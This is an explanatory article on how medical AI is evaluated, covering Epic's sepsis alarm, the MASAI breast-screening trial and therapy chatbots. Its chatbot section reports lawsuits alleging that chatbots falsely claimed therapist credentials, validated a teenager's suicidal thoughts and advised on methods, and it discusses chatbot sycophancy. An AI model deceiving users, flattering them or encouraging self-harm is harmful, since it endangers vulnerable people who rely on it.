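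Jercich reported at the time, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing habits vary between them. It had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

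### Alerts that come after the doctor has acted

Epic's definition of sepsis onset made the model look more useful than it was. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record, the patient's score rises and the alarm rings. A test that ignores the sequence of events would count this as a success, even though the doctor learned nothing from the alarm. This could happen with Epic's model because it used antibiotics as a predictor, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

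A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults tested this directly. When the researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment, the model did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

Published AUCs for the original model range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The lowest figure matches the result of the study that excluded everything after the doctor first acted, and the highest matches that of a study that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

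The 2021 study also gives a rough measure of how much the alarm could add to ordinary care. In 660 of the 843 cases the alarm caught, clinicians gave antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterward. That leaves 183 patients whom an alert might have helped get timely treatment, or one for every 38 flagged. The other 6,788 alerts were false or probably unnecessary. If each of the 183 alerts had led to faster treatment, the alarm would have been worth having only if one late treatment was at least as bad as 37 unhelpful alerts.

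A hospital could reasonably accept that ratio for an illness this deadly, but that assumes staff respond to the thirty-eighth alert as carefully as to the first.

### How a weak alarm can harm patients

Staff who hear many false alarms may respond more slowly, or not at all, even when an alarm is right. This *alarm fatigue* can make a ward less safe than it would be with no alarm. False alarms also take nurses away from other patients, and some flagged patients may receive antibiotics they do not need.

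Without the alarm, Michigan's clinicians would have had to find the 1,709 missed patients themselves, so a missed case does additional harm only if the lack of an alert changes what somebody does. The FDA describes how this can happen in its discussion of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. People may follow bad advice or fail to act because nothing prompted them.

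The Michigan researchers counted alerts and missed cases, but did not measure how often nurses ignored the alarm or were reassured when it did not sound. Their study therefore shows that the model detected sepsis poorly and gives good reason to suspect that it did harm, but does not establish how much.

One study, however, found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44 percent after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, consider that result highly prone to bias. The study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis patients from billing codes, and a campaign against sepsis may lead staff to diagnose milder cases. For example, if 20 of 100 sepsis patients die, and staff then also diagnose 50 mild cases with one death among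 them, the death rate falls from 20 to 14 percent even though nobody's treatment has improved.

### The revised model and its competitors

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible statistical method, and each health system can train it on its own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. It outperformed the original at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. The new version fixes much of the timing problem, because its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

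Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at nine hospitals in Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. The software scored patients in 198,494 encounters, but clinicians could not see the scores.

Other companies sought FDA authorisation. Prenosis obtained it in April 2024 for Sepsis ImmunoScore, which assesses patients only after a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture. In April 2026 the agency cleared a system from Bayesian Health that monitors all adult patients, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. It used the 510(k) route, with ImmunoScore as the predicate, even though ImmunoScore makes a single prediction for a much narrower group. The figures below for Bayesian Health's system come from a copy of the FDA file published by Innolitics.

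| Model and test | Sepsis cases caught | Other patients correctly not flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 33% | 83% | 12% |
| Epic version 2, four health systems (Wong and colleagues) | 60% (set by the researchers) | 83–96% | 13–26% |
| Epic version 2, Mass General Brigham (Dutta and colleagues) | 82% | 81% | 11% |
| Bayesian Health, four hospitals | 79% | 90% | 12% |

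The last column makes the products look more alike than they are. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the stays in the first test but in about 3 percent of encounters in the last two, and the rarer an illness is, the more false alarms there are for each true one. At a 3 percent rate, only about 6 percent of the original model's alerts would have been right. The Bayesian figure also counts every flag, while the others count each patient once. Even so, most alerts from the newer tools are false. Hospitals using Epic's second version would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within the next 12 hours.

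The second version's performance also varies between hospitals. To catch 60 percent of cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a very different share of cases. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count is not yet available. Wong's team therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers the share of Michigan's cases that the model caught from 60 percent to about 42 percent.

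The AUC also depends on the definition of sepsis. For the same patients at Mass General Brigham, it was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three standard definitions. A company can therefore report a higher AUC by choosing its definition after seeing the results.

Evidence that these tools save lives is still limited. CIDRAP cites a 2022 study of the Bayesian system that covered more than 764,000 encounters at five hospitals. Sepsis patients were 18 percent less likely to die when clinicians acted on the system's alerts. The result is encouraging, but clinicians chose which alerts to act on, and they may have acted more often when the ward was well staffed or the diagnosis was clear. Wong and colleagues did not measure the effect of Epic's second version on deaths, and Dutta and colleagues hid that version's scores from staff, so neither study could show whether it helps patients.

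### What the FDA now says about sepsis alarms

The 2016 law exempts decision support software from device regulation only if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

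The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). The main relaxation is for software that gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate. If such software meets the other conditions, the agency will use *enforcement discretion*, meaning that it will not enforce requirements that still apply in law. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

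The change does not loosen the rules for sepsis alarms. The FDA's examples of regulated devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. The agency reasons that someone who must act urgently has little time to check how the software reached its conclusion. For the same reason, it will enforce its rules for a program that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours, but may not for one that estimates a patient's general risk of heart disease.

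Hospital practice doesn't match this position. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. MedCity News described Bayesian's 2026 clearance as the first for an AI system that continuously monitors patients for sepsis, which implies that Epic's models had not been cleared. The FDA's guidance is not binding, and hundreds of hospitals have so far decided for themselves to accept the remaining doubt.

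### What a test before adoption would have cost

A hospital could have found the original model's main weakness by running it in the background, as Mass General Brigham did with the second version for five and a half months. The hospital would have needed to choose a definition of sepsis in advance, exclude scores generated after a clinician first responded, and count false alarms as well as cases caught.

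A large hospital could have tested the alarm in weeks rather than months. Michigan Medicine had about eight sepsis cases a day, so it would have had more than 100 in two weeks. With 100 cases, a measured sensitivity of 33 percent would have put the true sensitivity between roughly 24 and 43 percent. The margin of error on an AUC of 0.63 would have been about 0.06, small enough to rule out even the lowest AUC that Epic reported.

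Most of the expense would have been staff time, because the hospital's records already held the data. Analysts would have had to extract it, and clinicians to check a sample of cases; Dutta's team reviewed 35 records. The test would also have had a small downside for patients, since about eight would have gone without a potentially useful alert during the two weeks, at the rate in the 2021 study. A small hospital with one sepsis case a week would need about two years to collect 100 cases, so it would have to pool its data with similar hospitals or rely on someone else's test.

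FDA review takes longer. The agency received Bayesian's application in March 2025 and cleared it almost 14 months later, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*. Bayesian says its years of work with the agency also covered how to define sepsis, the risks of missed cases and alert fatigue, and monitoring after release.

Because sepsis is severe and needs to be detected earlier, it was reasonable to accept some uncertainty about Epic's model, but not uncertainty that a large hospital could have mostly removed in two weeks. Hospitals could then have introduced the alarm on a few wards at a time, in random order, and compared the results to learn how nurses respond to alerts and whether patients live longer.

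Such tests become harder once an alarm is in use. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used depends partly on those orders. The alarm can therefore help create the cases that appear to confirm its predictions. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions of Epic's model in the background, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for patients.

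## A breast-screening trial that measured benefit and harm at once

Swedish researchers tested an AI system for breast screening in a randomised trial, which Epic's sepsis alarm had not undergone before hospitals adopted it. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), women were randomly assigned to have their mammograms, or breast X-rays, read by radiologists either with the AI's support or in the usual way. The researchers measured the radiologists' workload and counted the cancers they found, the healthy women they called back, and the cancers that appeared in the two years after a clear result.

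### How the AI changed who read each image

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that the second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. That is a small gain for twice the reading, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

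The trial used Transpara, an AI system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, to give each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologist saw only after looking at the unmarked image. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for more tests. They always knew the score, and Lång's team wanted it to influence them. The team expected radiologists to search harder in high-risk images and to raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones.

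The trial enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer assigned each woman to a group after a radiographer had taken her images, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in. The radiologists did know, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read. An ethics board waived written consent, but women could opt out, and 127 of the first 80,160 did.

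A single reader might miss more cancers, so the researchers also set a safety limit. Once 80,000 women had joined, they could halt the trial if radiologists in the AI group were finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of the usual 5. The AI group's rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 with double reading, and the trial continued.

### What the trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers, recalls and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The counts of interval cancers and false alarms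 below are calculated from the published figures.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
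| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With the AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers, raised 7 more false alarms and did 44 percent fewer readings. The interval cancer rate was 12 percent lower, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the trial did not establish that the AI reduces interval cancers. Some coverage still presented the 12 percent drop as an achievement. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, correctly describes the drop as nonsignificant.

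### Why interval cancers test both benefit and harm

A higher detection rate can be misleading because of *overdiagnosis*, the finding of cancers that would never have caused symptoms or death. Doctors usually can't tell which cancers these are, so some women get treatment they don't need. If the extra cancers an AI found were all harmless, the detection rate would rise, but treating those cancers would only harm the women. Estimates of how common overdiagnosis is range from about 10 percent to more than 50 percent, depending on the method, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

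The interval cancer rate is harder to improve in this way, because finding a harmless cancer that would never have surfaced leaves the rate unchanged. The rate rises if the AI gives a dangerous tumour a low score, the single radiologist overlooks it, and the woman finds a lump before her next appointment. It falls if the AI draws attention to a tumour that two radiologists would have missed and that would otherwise have become an interval cancer.

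New misses and new catches can cancel out in the interval cancer rate, which also leaves out the harm of false alarms and unnecessary treatment, so MASAI's other counts matter too. Better reading also can't prevent most interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw no sign of cancer in 69 percent of cases.

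MASAI's figures are consistent with some overdiagnosis. Because the trial assigned women to the two groups at random, each group should have contained about the same number of cancers. But radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group at screening, and only 11 fewer appeared in that group afterwards. Chance may explain part of the difference of 65. The rest are either cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening or cancers that would never have caused harm.

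Every extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, whether or not it is harmless, so the rise in sensitivity doesn't settle the question. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 ÷ (338 + 93), or 78 percent. About two-thirds of the improvement would therefore have appeared even with no reduction in interval cancers.

The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Radiologists using the AI found 23 more *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless, but about half of the increase was high-grade and there was no increase in the lowest grade. They also found 53 more invasive cancers, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Among invasive interval cancers, the AI group had 16 fewer of the more aggressive types (43 versus 59) but about as many of the slow-growing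 luminal A type. We would hope to see this pattern if the AI were catching dangerous cancers early, but the numbers are small and Gommers and colleagues present them only descriptively.

The next round of screening should help show whether many of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. If they were simply found early, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group in that round. The drop will be too small to offset the extra cancers if many were overdiagnosed. Lång told AuntMinnieEurope, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, that the team plans to study that round.

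### How the trial tested for "no worse"

MASAI was mainly a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to show that the AI procedure was not much worse than double reading. If so, the procedure would be worth having for the saved work alone. An ordinary trial that finds no clear difference between two methods can't show this, because a small or careless study can miss a real difference.

The researchers instead chose a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss they would tolerate. They set it at 20 percent more interval cancers than with double reading, a ratio of 1.2. They assumed that the AI procedure was worse than that unless the data ruled it out. After follow-up, they divided the AI group's interval cancer rate by the double-reading group's and calculated a 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio. The AI procedure would pass if the whole confidence interval lay below 1.2, and they could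 call it better if the whole interval also lay below 1.

The table applies this test to the real result and three hypothetical ones, all with 93 interval cancers in the double-reading group. The calculations use a standard approximation that reproduces the published confidence interval.

| Interval cancers in the AI group | Ratio | 95 percent interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.96 | Better |
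| 82 (actual result) | 0.88 | 0.65–1.18 | Not worse by more than 20 percent |
| 84 | 0.90 | 0.67–1.21 | Not shown |
| 93 | 1.00 | 0.75–1.33 | Not shown |

The AI procedure passed, but two more interval cancers would have made it fail. It would also have failed if the two groups had done equally well, because interval cancers are so rare that there are fewer than 200 even among 100,000 women.

The researchers had to use judgment to set the margin at 20 percent, and Lång and colleagues say that they weighed interval cancers against workload. Roughly, for every 100,000 women screened, the margin allows up to 35 additional interval cancers, and the AI procedure saves about 92,000 readings. At the team's assumed speed of 50 readings an hour, that is 1,840 hours, or nearly a year of one radiologist's work. The 35 cancers are the most that the researchers were willing to leave possible, and their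 best estimate is that the AI prevented about 21. Even so, the women would bear any additional cancers while the clinic gained the hours. Whether that is fair depends partly on what the radiologists do with the time. If they use it to diagnose women who already have symptoms, patients gain as well.

A stricter margin would have required a much larger trial. If the AI procedure and double reading were equally good, a trial would need about 260,000 women to have an even chance of passing with a 20 percent margin, and about 960,000 with a 10 percent margin. Anyone who insists on a 10 percent margin therefore has to say who will pay for the larger trial and whether radiologists should read every image twice until it ends.

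### What the trial leaves open

All the radiologists worked at one centre, most had years of experience, and they used one make of X-ray machine and one AI product. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so nobody can tell from MASAI whether the AI works equally well across racial and ethnic groups. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, points out most of these limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), and adds that the trial did not assess long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness.

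MASAI also tested just one way of sharing the work between radiologists and software. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, added AI as an independent third reader, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a randomised trial that uses AI to choose women with negative mammograms for an additional MRI scan. The trial's main endpoint combines interval cancers with tumours that are large or have spread to the lymph nodes. Evidence for one of these arrangements does not necessarily apply to another.

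A trial of MASAI's size had little chance of showing an effect on deaths. British screening prevents about 1,300 deaths a year among 2.1 million women screened, or 6 per 10,000, according to figures from the University of Cambridge, and a modest improvement in reading would change that rate only slightly. Interval cancers are a reasonable substitute measure because they tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening, but fewer of them does not guarantee fewer deaths.

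Radiologists' skills may also change. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely too heavily on the AI. A radiologist who always reads with AI may slowly become worse at noticing what it misses. MASAI could not have detected this, because random assignment meant that the same radiologists read without AI in about half of their sessions.

### How screening programmes have used the evidence

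Several programmes in Sweden and Denmark introduced AI before the final results appeared, largely because they lacked staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. Any that copied MASAI's procedure after the 2023 safety analysis had good evidence that detection would not fall, but did not yet know its effect on interval cancers. Programmes that used other software or gave the AI a larger role accepted more uncertainty.

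Norway has been more cautious. *Bruk av kunstig intelligens ved mammografi* (2025), in the Norwegian medical association's journal, pointed to differences between the two countries in the women screened, the time between screenings and the recall rate, and reported that a similar Norwegian study was under way. Ireland's health service was "exploring" AI in October 2026 because of rising demand and a shortage of radiographers, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026).

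Britain is running its own trial, EDITH, with a planned 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), describes three groups. One has ordinary double reading, one has AI in place of the second reader, and one uses AI to decide how many people read each image, much as in Sweden. Each centre uses one of several AI products, chosen at random. Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the National Health Service (NHS) will change its procedure only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as current practice. The UK government's announcement of the trial, *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, said that the technology already allowed one specialist to do the work of two "safely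 and efficiently", although the trial is meant to test whether it does.

Unlike MASAI, EDITH sets its non-inferiority margin on recalls. The researchers consulted patient and public representatives and chose a limit of 2 additional recalls per 1,000 women, which would allow about 4,200 more a year across the 2.1 million British women screened. They will analyse recalls and the number of cancers found, the other main measure, before they have data on interval cancers, which need more than three years of follow-up. If the NHS decides on the first results, it will have to rely partly on MASAI to judge whether the additional cancers matter. Extrapolating from MASAI would be questionable because British women usually wait three years between screenings and Swedish women at most two, so a missed tumour has longer to grow in Britain.

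### Whether such trials are too slow for changing software

MASAI published its final result nearly five years after the first woman joined. By then ScreenPoint had moved from version 1.7 of Transpara, which the trial used, to version 2.1. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported in early 2025 that EDITH would start that April, but the first area, Cambridgeshire, did not start until November 2026. Critics of such trials can fairly object that a hospital following the evidence will always buy an older version of the software, and that women lose the benefit of better versions in the meantime.

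How much women lose by waiting for the AI depends on the screening they already have. Double reading already works well, and MASAI's best estimate is that the AI prevents one interval cancer for every 4,800 women screened. Half of the women in the trial got the AI while researchers were still studying it. Within 18 months, the trial produced a preliminary answer to the most urgent safety question, which was whether single reading would lower detection.

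American breast-screening clinics adopted an older generation of software, which marked suspicious areas, before any trial had measured its benefits and harms together. In one study that Lång and colleagues describe, detection of in situ cancers rose by 34 percent after clinics introduced the software, with no matching rise in invasive cancers. The software also increased false alarms and costs, and Lång and colleagues conclude that its use could not be justified.

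A new version doesn't always need a new trial. Lång's team is storing MASAI's mammograms so that researchers can run updated software on them and compare its scores with what happened to the women. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* made a similar comparison with Norwegian images. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent for version 1.7. Under MASAI's rules, about half as many of those cancers would go to a single reader. The share of interval cancers given the top score barely changed, from 45.0 to 44.5 percent. On this evidence, the update makes sorting mammograms by score safer, but there is little reason to expect it to reduce interval cancers.

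Testing an update on stored images takes weeks and puts no patient at risk, and the FDA proposed in 2026 to make more use of cheap tests for generative AI. But a test on stored images can't show how radiologists will react to the new scores. A screening programme could reasonably accept an update based on that test alone if the radiologists' work stays the same, but it should want another trial before letting the AI clear mammograms that no radiologist has read.

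## Therapy chatbots, where average benefit can hide rare and grave harm

The MASAI researchers could count interval cancers, the harm they feared most, because nearly 2 in every 1,000 women had one and each was diagnosed. The gravest harm from a therapy chatbot, such as encouraging a user to kill herself, may be much rarer, and it happens in a private conversation. A trial large enough to show that users feel better on average can still miss this harm completely.

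Older therapy chatbots chose their replies from a script. *Generative* chatbots compose each reply using a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. They can respond to anything a user types, but nobody can check all their replies in advance.

### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College ran the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot, and published the results in March 2025. They had first trained models on online support forums and transcripts of therapy sessions, but those models gave unsafe or useless replies. Experts then wrote training conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour.

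*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports on 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list. The Therabot group had four weeks of unlimited use with regular prompts, then four weeks in which they could still start conversations but received no prompts. They used it for six hours on average, and almost three-quarters of them were receiving no other treatment.

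Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that after eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51 percent in users with depression and 31 percent in those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19 percent in users at risk of an eating disorder. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, called the results comparable to those of good outpatient therapy, although no group in the trial received outpatient therapy.

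The percentages measure how much users changed from the start of the trial. People often join a trial when they feel especially bad, and some of them would have improved anyway. Therabot's effect is therefore the difference in improvement between its users and people on the waiting list, which is smaller than 51 percent if those on the waiting list also improved. Even that difference may overstate the chatbot's benefit, because its users received attention and had reason to expect help, while people on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing.

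A clinical team also supervised Therabot. Staff monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary, while software looked for signs of a crisis and offered the user a button to call emergency services or a hotline. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, said the team did not often see acute safety concerns or inappropriate replies, but was ready for them. Because the trial tested a supervised chatbot, it is much weaker evidence of how safe Therabot would be alone. Heinz concluded that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

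### Later trials are less encouraging

The 2026 review *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled trials of these chatbots. In ten studies with 1,301 participants, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations compared with the control groups, so the average user ended up with milder symptoms than roughly 66 percent of the control group. The effect varied considerably between studies. For anxiety, eight studies with 1,161 participants showed almost no effect (0.03 standard deviations), and the confidence interval ruled out a benefit larger than about 0.15.

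In a longer trial, access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a year, as Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*. About 1 in 8 women have depressive symptoms around the time they give birth, according to Shroff (2026) in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*. The result doesn't contradict the Therabot trial, which tested a different product on people with diagnosed or suspected disorders and prompted them to use it, but it is a reason not to assume that access to a chatbot is itself a benefit.

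Many people without a therapy chatbot could use ChatGPT instead, so a trial should ideally compare the two. In a pilot study, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. With about 60 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about half a standard deviation. The average effect on depression in the pooled trials was smaller than that.

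### Why these trials can't rule out grave harm

Even if Therabot had caused no grave harm to any of its 106 users, the true rate could still have been as high as 3/106, or 1 user in 35, by the 3/*n* rule. If the true rate were 1 in 5,000, a trial of this size would have had only a 2 percent chance of including one case.

| Users with no grave harm | Highest rate not ruled out | Grave harms at that rate among a million users |
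|---|---|---|
| 106 | 1 in 35 | 28,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3,000 |
| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 200 |

The uncertainty is large enough to change the benefit-risk judgement. Suppose a chatbot cures 1 in 10 users who would otherwise have stayed depressed. If it gravely harms 1 in 5,000, there are 500 recoveries for each grave harm, and many people would think the chatbot worth having. Almost nobody would think so if it gravely harmed 1 in 35, because there would be only three or four recoveries for each grave harm.

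Even 15,000 users would be enough only if researchers could tell which harms the chatbot had caused. Some people with depression harm themselves without using a chatbot. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 would do so during the trial, and that the chatbot adds another 1 in 5,000. If researchers only counted cases among people with and without the chatbot, they would need about 430,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. Reading the conversations is far more efficient because encouragement of self-harm is visible in the text, although it can't show whether the user would have come to harm anyway.

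### Deaths and lawsuits involving general chatbots

Most of the public evidence of grave harm concerns chatbots that nobody designed for therapy. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said that they had asked an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to the GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026). (The GAO, or Government Accountability Office, investigates federal policy for Congress.)

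The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) summarises three lawsuits. The mother of Sewell Setzer III sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after he used the service intensely for months and died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that a chatbot had falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. The parents of J.F., an autistic boy in Texas, alleged that he became violent towards them after using the same service. When he asked a chatbot playing a psychologist about a conflict with them, it replied that his "entire childhood" had been robbed from him. In the third case, ChatGPT allegedly validated 16-year-old Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts over several months, discouraged him from turning to his family and advised him on suicide methods before he died.

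These are allegations, and the companies may dispute what caused the deaths. But two of the three describe harm that developed over months, which an eight-week trial could not have detected.

The cases also fit a known weakness of chatbots, which tend to be *sycophantic*, meaning that they flatter users and agree with them, as the GAO explains. A good therapist sometimes has to challenge a patient's beliefs, especially if the patient is delusional or suicidal. Two researchers, Agnew and Ong, told an FDA committee in 2025 that general chatbots gave particularly unsafe replies to prompts about delusions and suicide. Sycophancy is hard to detect by asking users what they think of a chatbot, because agreement can feel like support.

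Nobody knows how common these harms are. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers on chatbots and mental health, published in August 2026. The reviewers listed 22 types of harm but found it unclear how often problems such as sycophancy occur and how they affect users. The article also describes a study in which 16 physicians graded chatbots' answers to 222 questions of the kind patients ask. They judged 5 percent of Claude's answers and 13.5 percent of GPT-4o's unsafe. That study covered general medicine and models that their makers have since replaced, so its rates can't be applied to mental health crises today.

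Some developers added safeguards after reports linked their chatbots to self-harm. Developers can also make a chatbot less sycophantic by changing its instructions or the behaviour its training rewards. But the GAO reports that experts doubt whether some of these safeguards work and will keep up as the technology changes. Independent researchers could find out by studying the chatbots' conversations with users, which the companies hold.

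### How the word "wellness" changes the test

Under US law, a chatbot is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. If the maker says only that it helps people handle stress, it may not count as a device, or the FDA may consider it low-risk and choose not to enforce the requirements for devices. The same software could therefore need a clinical trial or no evidence at all, depending on what its maker claims.

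Users don't keep to these categories. *Generative AI–Powered Mental Wellness Chatbot for College Student Mental Wellness* (Reyes-Portillo, So and colleagues, 2025) tested the "wellness" chatbot Wayhaven on 50 students, all with raised symptoms of depression or anxiety. The researchers, who included company staff, measured changes in those symptoms but had no control group.

Companies argue that wellness chatbots meet a real need at low risk. Slingshot AI sells Ash, an app for stress and relationship problems, and repeatedly tells users that the app can't diagnose them and that they should combine it with professional care. Slingshot's psychologist, Thomas Hull, argued to the FDA's committee that current rules already deal with the main risks. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, replied that wellness and treatment overlap, and that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a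 mild problem to a crisis. Zuckerman's argument is stronger, because an on-screen warning isn't evidence of how the chatbot behaves in a crisis.

The current rule can also penalise the more cautious product. Woebot used scripted replies, so it could not improvise dangerous advice, though it could still miss a crisis. In 2025 its maker closed the consumer app, which served about 1.5 million people. The California Assembly committee attributes the closure to difficulties with FDA authorisation and to competition from chatbots such as ChatGPT, which need no authorisation because they make no medical claims.

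By November 2026 the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot for mental health care, though it had admitted some therapy products to TEMPO, a pilot programme that allows use before authorisation. Two companies advertise that their chatbots have qualified for faster review, which does not guarantee approval.

### What the FDA's advisers asked for

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what evidence it should require from generative AI devices for mental health. The discussion centred on a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The FDA then asked about riskier versions. The table draws on the minutes, FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

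| Proposed use | Committee's view | Evidence it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| On prescription, for adults with diagnosed depression | Could widen access, with substantial risks | Better comparators than a waiting list, few exclusions, measures of daily functioning, and the rate of missed safety events |
| Without prescription, for people already diagnosed | Only for mild depression | Evidence as strong as for supervised use, and long-term safety data |
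| Without prescription, diagnosing and treating depression by itself | Much riskier | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, and extensive randomised trials |
| The same, for several conditions | Riskiest of all | A very high standard of proof, and monitoring in real use |
| For people aged 21 or under | Riskier than for adults | Large trials involving child specialists |

The request for few exclusions matters because trials that exclude the most unwell people also exclude those a chatbot is most likely to harm. The committee also wanted independent investigators to run trials "over a substantial duration of time", according to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). Longer trials would help detect harms that develop slowly, but neither measure would make a trial large enough to find a harm that affects 1 user in 5,000.

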